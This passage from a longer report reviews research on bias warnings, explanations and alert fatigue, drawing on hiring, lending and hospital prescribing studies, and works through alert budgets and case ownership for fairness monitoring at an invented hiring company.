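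The rate of agreement with the AI does not have this problem, because extra decisions make an average rate more precise without raising or lowering it. The 2.2-point fall is therefore the more dependable result. It is still considerably uncertain with 48 people, and the true effect could be anything from a rise of two points to a fall of between six and seven.

### Bias that works through another characteristic

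Participants in the parole experiment could see each prisoner's ethnicity. Many systems instead rely on a proxy for ethnicity or sex, meaning a characteristic that differs between groups, such as postcode. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested warnings about both direct bias and bias through a proxy in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their warning included an impact ratio, which makes it one of the closest tests of a fairness alert given to people who decide individual cases.

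The study used judgments from 350 participants about whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each participant judged ten applicants with an AI prediction for each, read a warning, and then judged ten more. In each set of ten, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay, so the women's rate was 0.67 times the men's. Some participants could see each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the AI's predictions were less favorable for applicants from women's colleges. Some also saw a bar chart explaining how each characteristic had affected the prediction.

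According to the warning, decision-makers should follow the 80% rule to avoid discrimination. It gave the AI's acceptance rates for men and women in the first ten cases and the ratio between them, about 65%. Some participants who saw universities also received a chart showing which colleges had mostly female students.

| What participants received | When they saw gender | When they saw university |
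|---|---|---|
| Explanation without a warning | Noticed the bias more, but decisions became less equal | Did not notice the bias more, and decisions became less equal |
| Warning without an explanation | No significant change | No significant change, though those who also got the college chart noticed the bias more |
| Warning added to an explanation | Accepted more women, but the ratio did not rise significantly | Noticed the bias more, and decisions became more equal |
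| Warning and explanation, compared with neither | Noticed the bias more, but decisions were no more equal | Noticed the bias more, but decisions were no more equal |

On its own, a statement that the system had failed the 80% rule had no measurable effect. It helped only people who already had an explanation. The last row shows that the explanations had made participants accept fewer women, and that the warning mostly reversed this. An organisation that shows caseworkers the reasons for each recommendation may need to add a warning, but this study gives no reason to expect fairer decisions than if it showed neither.

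Participants made fairer decisions than the AI in every condition, with or without a warning. But the fairness ratios are crude because each is based on only five men and five women. If a participant selected one more woman than the AI did and otherwise followed it, the ratio rose from 0.67 to 1.00. The researchers also counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the AI. Many people who recognised the bias against women's colleges either chose neutral or went along with the prediction, so the results may not capture some of their doubts.

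The study also had no group that judged the second ten applicants without a warning, so some of the change between the two sets could come from practice. But practice would not easily explain why the warning helped only participants who had an explanation.

Participants' written reasons show where the warning failed. One suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the charts whether the prediction was discriminatory. Others struggled to remember which colleges were which. One person switched a women's college applicant from "complete" to "late" because the explanation contained more negatives than positives, although the positives would have outweighed the negatives if the college had been left out. Another trusted the AI anyway, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

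More successful participants found something to check. One overrode a prediction that a woman would repay late after seeing that the AI had expected a man with the same occupation to repay on time. Goyal and colleagues note that such comparisons were difficult because people saw one applicant at a time. Someone who wanted to accept more women could not tell which of them deserved it most.

### More overrides without better ones

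A warning can narrow a gap between groups without helping anyone spot the AI's mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI suggested an answer for each biography and was right for eight. Its six mistakes all followed a gender stereotype. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

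Everyone got the same suggestions, but one group saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", another saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband", and a third saw no highlights. Highlighting the gendered words worked as an implicit bias warning, and participants who saw those highlights rated the AI as less fair (2.5 out of 5, against 3.5 for those who saw job-related words highlighted).

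They also overrode the AI more often. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, Gallaga reports an increase of 4.5 percentage points compared with the job-related highlights. But the additional overrides did not significantly change accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. Always accepting the AI's suggestion would have been right 57.1% of the time.

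Fairness still appeared to improve. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to 9.7 points because participants made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men.

Suppose reviewers wrongly turn down 40 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 100 qualified men. After a warning, they turn down 30 of each. The gap has disappeared, but they still reject 60 qualified people. An organisation may reasonably prefer to share the errors equally, so that no group bears most of the harm from a faulty system. But it should not conclude that its reviewers have learned to recognise unfair recommendations, because they could produce the same figures by simply favouring women a little more.

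The job-related highlights had the opposite effect. Participants who saw them found the AI fairer and followed its stereotyped suggestions more, which widened the gap, even though the suggestions were the same. People were reacting to visible signs of gender rather than the pattern in the results. If caseworkers get warnings on only some applications, they might similarly assume that an application without one is safe.

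People's existing opinions also affect how they respond. *Explaining Models*, a 2019 study of how explanations affect judgments of fairness, found that explanations of a single case were better than explanations of the whole model at exposing unfair differences between cases. It also found that one type of explanation was especially good at revealing that a characteristic such as race had changed the result, but only to people who already thought it unfair to use that characteristic. Explanations of the whole model made people who trusted machine learning more confident that the model was fair. The same explanation could therefore alarm some caseworkers and reassure others.

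### Recommending an action or describing a risk

The wording of the system's own advice may matter more than any warning added to it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts for an experiment about a fictional crisis hotline. Each participant read eight summaries of calls about a man in a mental health emergency and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might become violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

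One group decided without AI. The others had advice from either a biased system, which suggested calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men, or an unbiased one. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the system would have recommended medical help, participants in the flag groups saw no flag.

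The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that a man's race or religion made no difference. For example, if participants called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police for about 40% of Black men.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
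| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the figures for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. People who had shown no measurable bias on their own began to discriminate when given a biased system's recommendations about what to do, but not when given flags from the same system. The recommendations affected clinicians about as much as everyone else.

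Based on the published margins of error, the difference between recommendations and flags is clear for Muslim men but could be due to chance for Black men. The evidence that flags had less influence overall is stronger. A biased recommendation to call the police raised the odds of doing so 2.8 times among clinicians and 3.8 times among non-experts, while a biased flag had no detectable effect on either group.

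The weaker influence of flags is also a drawback when the system is right. Among clinicians, the unbiased system's recommendations raised the odds of calling the police 2.7 times, but its flags raised them only 1.6 times. Among non-experts, its flags had no significant effect. Replacing recommendations with flags therefore protects an organisation against a bad system partly by making a good one less useful.

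Adam and colleagues also point out that stating a man's race and religion so plainly may have put participants on their guard. A name, voice or photograph might have revealed biases that the written summaries did not.

These flags marked a risk of violence in one call, and nobody told participants that the system treated groups differently, so they were not fairness alerts. The experiment therefore can't show that a bias warning would have protected anyone from the biased recommendations. It concerns the earlier question of how to present the system's output so that less of its bias reaches the decision.

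Other research supports the distinction between predictions and recommendations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, an article about bail in Kentucky, reports that judges changed their decisions when recommendations appeared alongside an algorithm's predictions, even though the predictions stayed the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compares a design built around recommendations with one built around hypotheses in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants performed equally well with both, but recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they needed to make a judgment. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

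A descriptive bias warning, such as "impact ratio for group B: 0.70", may be as easy to ignore as the flags were. An instruction such as "interview this applicant" would probably have more effect, but caseworkers might follow it as uncritically as participants followed the biased recommendations. Instructions for reviewing the application that leave the decision to the caseworker might avoid both problems, although none of these experiments tested them.

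### What a caseworker can do about a group pattern

A caseworker who sees the 0.70 beside a rejected application from group B might infer that this applicant is more likely than others to have been wrongly turned down. At the invented company, the reverse is true:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the system turned down | 140 | 158 |
| Qualified applicants among them | 32 | 20 |
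| Share qualified | 23% | 13% |

Only about one in eight of B's rejected applicants is qualified, compared with almost one in four of A's. If caseworkers tried to equalise the selection rates by choosing 18 more people from B at random, they could expect two, or perhaps three, to be qualified. If they chose 18 of A's rejected applicants at random instead, they could expect about four.

The case for rereading B's applications would be stronger if the system actually rejected qualified people from B more often. Suppose it had recommended only 20 of the 50 qualified people in B instead of 30, along with the same 12 unqualified ones. It would then have rejected 168 people from B, 30 of them qualified. Rereading those applications could fix some unfair decisions, but more than four out of five of the rejections would have been correct, and the warning wouldn't show which ones.

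A group figure alone is a poor reason to change an individual decision, but a better reason for a caseworker to rely less on the system's score and judge the application directly. Forming an opinion before looking at the score seems sensible, since the child welfare workers who corrected their tool's mistakes worked in that order. But it may not make a warning more effective. In the experiment with court warnings, bail decisions were the same whether or not participants had first decided without the machine's prediction.

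Comparing similar cases gives the caseworker a more definite task. If the system rejected someone from B with five years' relevant experience, the caseworker can look for an applicant from A with about the same experience and see what the system decided. One pair proves little, but it may reveal a reason for the rejection unrelated to the job. The software would have to make similar cases easy to find, because a caseworker who sees one application at a time has the same problem as the participants in the loan study.

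Caseworkers can also examine the pattern in their own decisions, which they control more directly than the system's. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) worked with 99 people whose earlier judgments about income or credit risk had shown bias. Some saw only the percentage of each group they had rated as, for example, high risk. An AI showed others the criteria they seemed to be using and how a fairer version of them would judge particular people.

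The two methods did not differ significantly in how much they reduced bias. The guidance did more to make people question their criteria, but the plain percentages are far simpler to produce. Every group received some feedback, so we can't tell from the study how much either method achieved by itself. At the invented company, such feedback would fit better in a monthly summary of each caseworker's choices than beside every application, because a percentage is only meaningful when it is based on a reasonable number of decisions.

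The most useful case warning would name a cause that the caseworker can check in the file, as the audio-quality warning does in the hypothetical interview system that Gaube and colleagues describe. Suppose the engineer at the invented company finds that the system lowers its score for career breaks, which are more common in group B. The warning could then appear on any application with a long break, whichever group the applicant belongs to:

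> **This applicant has a 14-month career break.** The system lowers scores for breaks longer than six months, which are more common among applicants from group B. This job does not require continuous employment. Assess the applicant's experience yourself before you look at the score.

This wording connects the proxy to the group, as the college chart did in the loan study, and includes an instruction about the review but not about the outcome. It should also cover applicants from A whom the system marked down for the same reason. Nobody has tested this wording, and the engineer would do better to remove the penalty than to rely on caseworkers to correct for it. Until then, a caseworker can check the employment history for the experience the job needs and reject applicants who lack it, even when a warning is on the screen. If the 0.70 is the only information available, the caseworker can still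 judge the application on its merits and report any apparently wrong rejection to someone who can look for the cause.

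## Keeping alerts few enough to be answered

If the invented company put a warning beside every application from group B, its caseworkers would see the same message 200 times a month and would probably stop reading it. Few studies have examined alert fatigue in fairness monitoring, so the best evidence comes from hospitals, where software checks each prescription and warns the doctor if, for example, two drugs interact badly or the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug.

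Prescribing alerts work much like fairness alerts. In both, software applies a rule and sends a message to a professional, who can act on it or dismiss it. Prescribing alerts are far better documented, though. Hospital systems log every alert and response, which gives researchers millions of cases to count. Pharmacists can later read a patient's records and judge whether the doctor was right to dismiss the alert.

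### How often doctors dismiss alerts

In earlier studies, doctors overrode, or dismissed, between 49% and 96% of alerts, as Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) note in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

Doctors at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013 (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*). At a Saudi hospital, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Staff at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

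Doctors at a hospital in Seoul overrode a smaller share, 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*). The hospitals use different software and count different kinds of alert, so the figures do not show whose doctors are more careful.

### When dismissing an alert is right

Many overrides are correct. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, most of which had experts check doctors' decisions against guidelines and patients' records. Depending on the study, the experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interactions. For alerts about kidney function it was 12% to 88%. (The review's text gives a minimum of 27%, but its table includes a study that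 found 12%.)

Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had already tolerated the drug. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The other alerts concerned problems that someone was already dealing with or that did not matter for that patient.

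In Alabama, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. But doctors there overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones (98.9%). These similar rates are a better sign of alert fatigue than the high overall rate, because attentive doctors would presumably treat the two kinds of alert differently. Some doctors told the researchers informally that they expect the alerts and dismiss them with a meaningless reason, such as the default. Studies that judge overrides partly by the stated reason may therefore count too many as justified.

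Suppose two teams each get 100 alerts, ten of them real, and each dismisses 90. One team dismisses only the false alarms. The other dismisses alerts at random, and so on average dismisses nine of the ten real ones. Both have an override rate of 90%, so a manager would have to check a sample of the dismissed alerts to tell the teams apart.

### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for two processes. In overload, people get so much information that they lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. In desensitisation, people respond less to a particular alert the more often they have seen it. The remedy for overload is to send fewer uninformative alerts or simplify the work, and the remedy for desensitisation is to retire old alerts or change how they look.

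Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at community health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A reminder might prompt them to offer a flu vaccine, for example. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

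If overload causes fatigue, clinicians with more alerts, more repeats or more work should accept a smaller share of their alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. From a starting rate of 20%, acceptance would drop to 14% with one more reminder per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient in the same year. The numbers of patients and visits made no significant difference.

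If desensitisation causes alert fatigue, clinicians would accept a new reminder often at first and less often later. The researchers could follow only six new reminders, seen by 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere late in the season.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results fit overload and not desensitisation, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The finding about repeated reminders fits both explanations, because a repeated reminder is both uninformative and another exposure. Dismissals may also cause repeats, rather than result from them. A vaccine reminder presumably stops once the patient has had the vaccine, so clinicians who dismiss more reminders would see more repeats.

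Other research shows responses falling over time. In a study cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In Seoul, overrides began to rise after 12 months, and the average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. But the software also began producing alerts more often at about that time, and override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts, so overload could explain part of the rise.

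Reducing repeated alerts is a reasonable first step because it should help under either explanation. Redesigning an alert every few months just to make it look new has less support.

### Removing low-value alerts

Turning off less serious alerts can reduce interruptions without making people much more likely to accept the alerts that remain. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that stopped warning doctors about intermediate drug interactions but kept the warnings about severe ones. The share of prescriptions that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of alerts that doctors accepted rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%.

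Even that small rise may not mean that doctors paid more attention. Among prescriptions with a single alert, doctors accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%), so the number of accepted alerts fell by more than half even as the rate rose. The hospital could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier data, so doctors may already have been accepting 3.9% of the severe ones before the change. They also accepted no more of the other kinds of alert than before.

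A hospital in Boston provides a better test because it could compare alerts of the same severity before and after it cut the total. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, report that the hospital halved the number of interaction alerts in 2016 by hiding the least serious ones. Acceptance of the most serious alerts rose, but only from 9.1% to 12.7%, so doctors still overrode almost nine in ten. Wright and colleagues suggest that cutting the number of alerts may not be enough to restore trust once people have lost it. If so, it is better to start with few alerts than to cut them later.

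A stricter alert threshold also delays detection. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated a fraud model that began wrongly declining more payments from one group of customers. A monitor set to the normal threshold took an average of 18 batches of transactions to detect the change. It took 35 at the next stricter level, and at the level after that it missed one change in five. The paper recommends the normal threshold because of the legal risk of discrimination, even though it produces more false alarms.

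Some alerts need repair instead of removal. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a message that asks doctors to check a new patient's medicines. It appears by mistake if the doctor opens the form before the pharmacist has finished with it. The invented company would have the same problem if its software compared groups A and B while half the month's applications still had no recommendation.

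### Ranking alerts by severity

Severity tiers are meant to make serious alerts stand out. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one centre displayed the alerts differently according to severity.

| Alerts that doctors complied with | With tiers | Without tiers |
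|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The system with tiers made it impossible to prescribe the most dangerous combinations, so the 100% is not evidence of better judgment. The figures for moderately severe alerts are more informative, because doctors at both centres could dismiss those. But doctors were not randomly assigned to the two centres, which may have differed in other ways.

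The Boston hospital later found that acceptance depends heavily on what each tier requires a doctor to do. Its old software blocked the most dangerous combinations, required a reason before a doctor could dismiss a moderate alert, and displayed minor alerts as a line of text. In 2015 it switched to a commercial system whose three tiers differed only in colour, icon and label, and doctors could dismiss any alert with one click. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for moderate ones.

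The new system also produced more than five times as many interaction alerts, many of them less important, but that does not fully explain the drop. Doctors accepted 29.6% of alerts about one common combination, citalopram and omeprazole, in the old system but only 8.9% in the new one. Wright and colleagues suspect that timing mattered too. The old alerts appeared as soon as the doctor chose a drug, whereas the new ones appeared together at the end, after the doctor had filled in the details.

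Fairness alerts have no agreed severity scale, and the obvious scales conflict. The table below uses the same four sets of results as the earlier comparison of thresholds. The last column shows how many more people from group B would have been selected at group A's rate.

| Selected from A and from B | Impact ratio | Shortfall in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 and 2 of 200 | 0.50 | 2 people |
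| 60 of 200 and 42 of 200 | 0.70 | 18 people |
| 190 of 200 and 160 of 200 | 0.84 | 30 people |
| 1,500 of 5,000 and 1,400 of 5,000 | 0.93 | 100 people |

Ranking the four cases by ratio gives the opposite order from ranking them by people affected. Sorting by shortfall alone would put large employers with minor disparities first, so the company could use its usual threshold to decide which results trigger an alert, then sort those alerts by shortfall.

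It could also account for the strength of the evidence. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), software flagged hospital patients whose treatment looked unusual. About 25% of its weakest alerts were correct, compared with 66% of its stronger ones.

### Combining repeats

Fairness monitors can easily repeat the same alert because a disparity often lasts for months. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) simulated the monitoring of 21 models that developers had adjusted to bring a fairness gap below 0.1. The adjustment had failed for nine of them, and the monitor flagged the problem almost as soon as the simulation began. In real use, a monitor like this could send the same alert at every check until someone fixed the model or changed the limit.

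The company could instead treat a continuing disparity as one open case. After the first alert at 0.70, the dashboard would show "open since March" and update the ratio each month without sending a new alert. The software should still send another alert if the ratio fell much further, for instance to 0.55, because a second fault might have appeared. A new alert would also make sense if nobody had worked on the case by an agreed date.

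Alerts with the same cause can share a case as well. If the system marks applicants down for career breaks, group B may fall below the limit for 12 jobs in the same month. An engineer who gets 12 separate messages may look into the same rule 12 times, or look into it once and ignore the other messages. A single message listing the 12 jobs would be quicker to read and would point to a shared cause.

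### Interrupting less, or blocking the action

The alerts in Seoul appear below the prescription as the doctor types, coloured by seriousness. They disappear if the doctor corrects the order, and nobody has to click on anything. The override rate of 61.9% is low for a hospital, but there was no comparison with pop-up messages. Also, more than half of the alerts concerned doses, which a doctor can correct without giving up the drug.

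Most group alerts can use a quieter display, since people rarely need to respond to a monthly impact ratio within minutes. The company could put new cases on a list for a weekly meeting and save immediate messages for sudden changes, such as when the system recommends almost nobody from group B after a software update. People may stop opening the list, so it needs a fixed review time and someone responsible for it.

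At the other extreme, a hard stop prevents the user from continuing. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested a slightly weaker version in a randomised trial published in 2010. According to Penn Medicine, the alert blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding, unless they went through a deliberately inconvenient procedure. The trial assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to this block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

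Clinicians left the drug unordered for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of the blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% under the usual practice. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients with the blocking alert had to wait for a drug they needed, though none was harmed. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving some patients without it would be unethical.

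In hiring, the equivalent would be software that suspends recommendations for a job until a manager reviews the alert. At the invented company, with 200 applicants per group, that would halt a system that treats both groups equally about once every seven months, and applicants from both groups would have to wait. A block is easier to justify for a large disparity that has lasted several months. The company would still need a way to fill urgent vacancies during a block, and a record of who used it.

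### Engineers who monitor models

Engineers who watch AI systems describe problems much like those in hospitals. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports on interviews with 18 machine learning engineers. Many of them set alerts on every input and prediction, which caused so many false alarms that people silenced alerts and could miss real failures. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. At one company, new staff dreaded their first shifts on call because they didn't know where to look, so new staff there now shadow a colleague until they recognise the usual patterns.

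Experienced engineers preferred to see every alert and do the filtering themselves, since they can learn something about how the system is running even from a false alarm. That may work for a specialist who knows the system well, but it would be harder for a manager who sees a fairness alert every few weeks.

Fairness alerts also compete for attention with other alerts. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, lists warnings about data quality, performance, policy violations, security and privacy that can arrive at the same time. It adds that repeated alerts with no clear remedy can lead teams to ignore monitoring or switch it off. Even if a company sends only two fairness alerts a month, staff may miss them among hundreds of technical ones.

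*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who monitored fairness far less often than performance or speed. Some complained of alert fatigue from false alarms, and some had trouble setting thresholds.

### Alerts from AI, and AI that filters alerts

Doctors may respond differently to an alert from an AI model than to one from a fixed rule. In one study of early warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 30% of nurses but 9% of doctors and other providers reported that an alert had changed what they did, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Ancker and colleagues found a similar difference with ordinary drug alerts. Nurse practitioners accepted them about four times as often as doctors did, although both rates were below 1%.

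*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey, found that nurses with more alert fatigue were somewhat more inclined to override AI alerts. Fewer than one in five of the nurses surveyed had received structured exposure to such tools, so the answers are mostly predictions of how they would act.

More accurate alerts could create the opposite problem. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, based on interviews with junior doctors in Australia, suggests that busy staff might accept AI alerts automatically because the alerts are usually right, which is a form of automation bias. The doctors had used only rule-based alerts, so the suggestion is untested. In hiring, a manager who trusted every fairness alert might order changes to a system because of chance variation in one month's results.

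AI can also reduce the number of alerts that people see. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that filters and ranks security alerts, links related ones and writes summaries. *AlertGuardian* (2026) reports that a similar tool cut one cloud computing system's alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* reports that an AI filter reduced the alerts reaching staff by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509, at clinics that monitor patients' hearts with implanted recorders.

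These are reductions in workload, which a filter can also achieve by hiding alerts that matter. One engineer told Shankar and Garcia about a project to build a model that would decide whether to display an alert based on how often engineers had acted on that type before. That would be a poor way to filter fairness alerts. If nobody had acted on past alerts because the recipients lacked the authority to change anything, the model would learn to hide similar alerts in future.

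### An alert budget for the hiring company

An alert budget is the number of alerts that staff have time to investigate properly:

alerts per month = (staff hours × 60) / minutes per investigation

Suppose the invented company now monitors 50 jobs, each with 200 applicants per group a month. Its staff have 30 hours a month for fairness alerts, and each investigation takes six hours, so they can investigate five alerts a month.

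Suppose also that the system's true selection rates are 30% and 21% for two of the jobs, although the groups are equally well qualified, and 30% for both groups in the other 48. The false alarm and detection rates worked out earlier give the expected workload for three possible rules:

| Rule | Alerts per month | Share of alerts that are real | Hours per month | Unfair jobs caught at each check |
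|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8, checked monthly | 8.7 | 18% | 52 | 78% |
| Ratio below 0.7, checked monthly | 2.1 | 48% | 13 | 50% |
| Ratio below 0.8, checked every two months | 1.8 | 47% | 11 | 86% |

The first rule requires 52 hours of work, but staff have only 30. The other two fit easily within that time. Checking every two months is again better than loosening the limit, except that it adds a delay of up to a month.

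If that delay is unacceptable, the company could keep the monthly check and add a quick first look. An engineer might spend 30 minutes checking for data errors, the group sizes and the true positive rate gap, and then fully investigate only the 40% of alerts that still look worrying. The average time per alert would be:

30 + (0.4 × 360) = 174 minutes

The budget would rise to 1,800 / 174, or about ten alerts a month. That covers the average of 8.7, but the number varies by chance and would exceed ten in nearly one month out of four. In those months, staff could start with the largest shortfalls and carry the rest over. They should also fully investigate a few randomly chosen alerts that were dismissed at the first look, to check whether any were real problems.

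An investigation may take longer than six hours. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, about 40% of practitioners needed three days or more to find and fix a problem with an AI system, although that time includes waiting and repairs. The company could time its first ten investigations and recalculate. The example also covers only one comparison per job, and adding age bands or ethnic groups would multiply the alerts.

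Going over the alert budget can mean that the company needs a better rule or more staff, but it is a bad reason to ignore real disparities. If 20 of the 50 jobs were unfair, the first rule would produce about 20 alerts a month, most of them real. Loosening the limit would bring the number back within budget without helping the applicants. The company should look for a common cause, or stop using the system for those jobs until it has found one.

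### How fairness alerts differ from medical ones

Fairness alerts are much rarer than clinical alerts. The typical clinician in the New York study received more than 5,000 reminders and drug alerts a year, or about 20 per working day. Even under the rule that produces the most alerts, the hiring company's whole team would receive about 100 a year. Volume is therefore less likely to cause fatigue, unless the alerts share an inbox with hundreds of technical warnings. But staff also get less practice, and someone who handles one alert a month may never learn to recognize a real problem.

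Fairness alerts also take longer to check than drug alerts. A doctor who knows the patient can often judge a drug alert in seconds, but an engineer may spend a day finding out why one group's ratio fell. A share of false alarms that doctors would barely notice could therefore take up a fairness team's whole month.

The harm from wrongly dismissing a fairness alert is also harder to see than the harm from wrongly dismissing a medical one. A doctor who ignores a warning about warfarin may later treat the same patient for bleeding, but a manager is unlikely to meet the qualified people whom the system turned down. Staff can therefore dismiss real alerts for years and believe they were right.

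The small numbers even make fatigue itself hard to detect. Suppose staff investigate 40 of 50 alerts in the first half of a year and 35 of 50 in the second, a fall from 80% to 70%. The standard error of that difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.086

The fall of ten percentage points is slightly larger than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A hospital with thousands of alerts a month would notice a fall of that size within weeks, but the company would need several years of records. The company would learn more by asking staff why they dismissed each alert and having a colleague recheck some of those decisions.

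## Giving each alert an owner and a required response

Staff who have time to investigate an alert may still do nothing if no one is responsible for the result. Each alert therefore needs an owner, one named person who keeps the case open until someone fixes the problem or records why it needs no fix.

### Reports that changed awareness but not care

A medical trial shows what can happen when professionals get figures about a disparity but no required response. *Cultural competency training and performance reports to improve diabetes care* (Sequist, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2010) studied 124 primary care clinicians at eight health centres in eastern Massachusetts. Their 7,557 patients with diabetes were 36% Black and 64% white. At the start, 46% of white patients and 40% of Black patients had their blood sugar under control. The gaps were wider for cholesterol (55% and 43%) and blood pressure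 (32% and 24%).

The researchers randomly assigned groups of clinicians either to a control group or to a programme of training and monthly reports. The training covered caring for patients from different cultural backgrounds. The reports compared Black and white patients on the three measures and showed clinicians how they compared with the rest of their practice, according to Sequist's *Improving Health Outcomes by Linking the Clinic to the Community*. The results after a year were:

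| | Training and reports | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who acknowledged racial disparities across the eight centres | 82% | 59% |
| Clinicians who acknowledged them in their own centre | 70% | 51% |
| Clinicians who acknowledged them among their own patients | 63% | 43% |
| Black patients with blood sugar under control | 48% | 45% |
| Black patients with cholesterol under control | 48% | 49% |
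| Black patients with blood pressure under control | 23% | 25% |

All three differences in awareness were statistically significant, but none of the differences in care were. An organisation that had asked staff only whether they understood the problem would have judged the programme a success.

More than a third of the clinicians with reports still did not acknowledge a disparity among their own patients. Some may have been defensive, but others may have seen no gap in their figures. If the patients had been evenly spread, each clinician would have had about 22 Black and 39 white patients. At the starting rates for blood sugar, chance would have erased or reversed the gap for about one clinician in three. Chance can distort a report on one person's decisions, as it can an alert about a small group, because both are based on few cases.

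Thorlby, Jorgensen and Ayanian (2011) interviewed 17 of the clinicians afterwards for *Clinicians' Views of an Intervention to Reduce Racial Disparities in Diabetes Outcomes*. Most accepted that the disparities existed but thought they could change only some of the causes, for instance by switching patients to cheaper generic drugs. Some did not feel able to act on the reports at all. All named extra services that would have helped, such as nutrition advice suited to a patient's culture.

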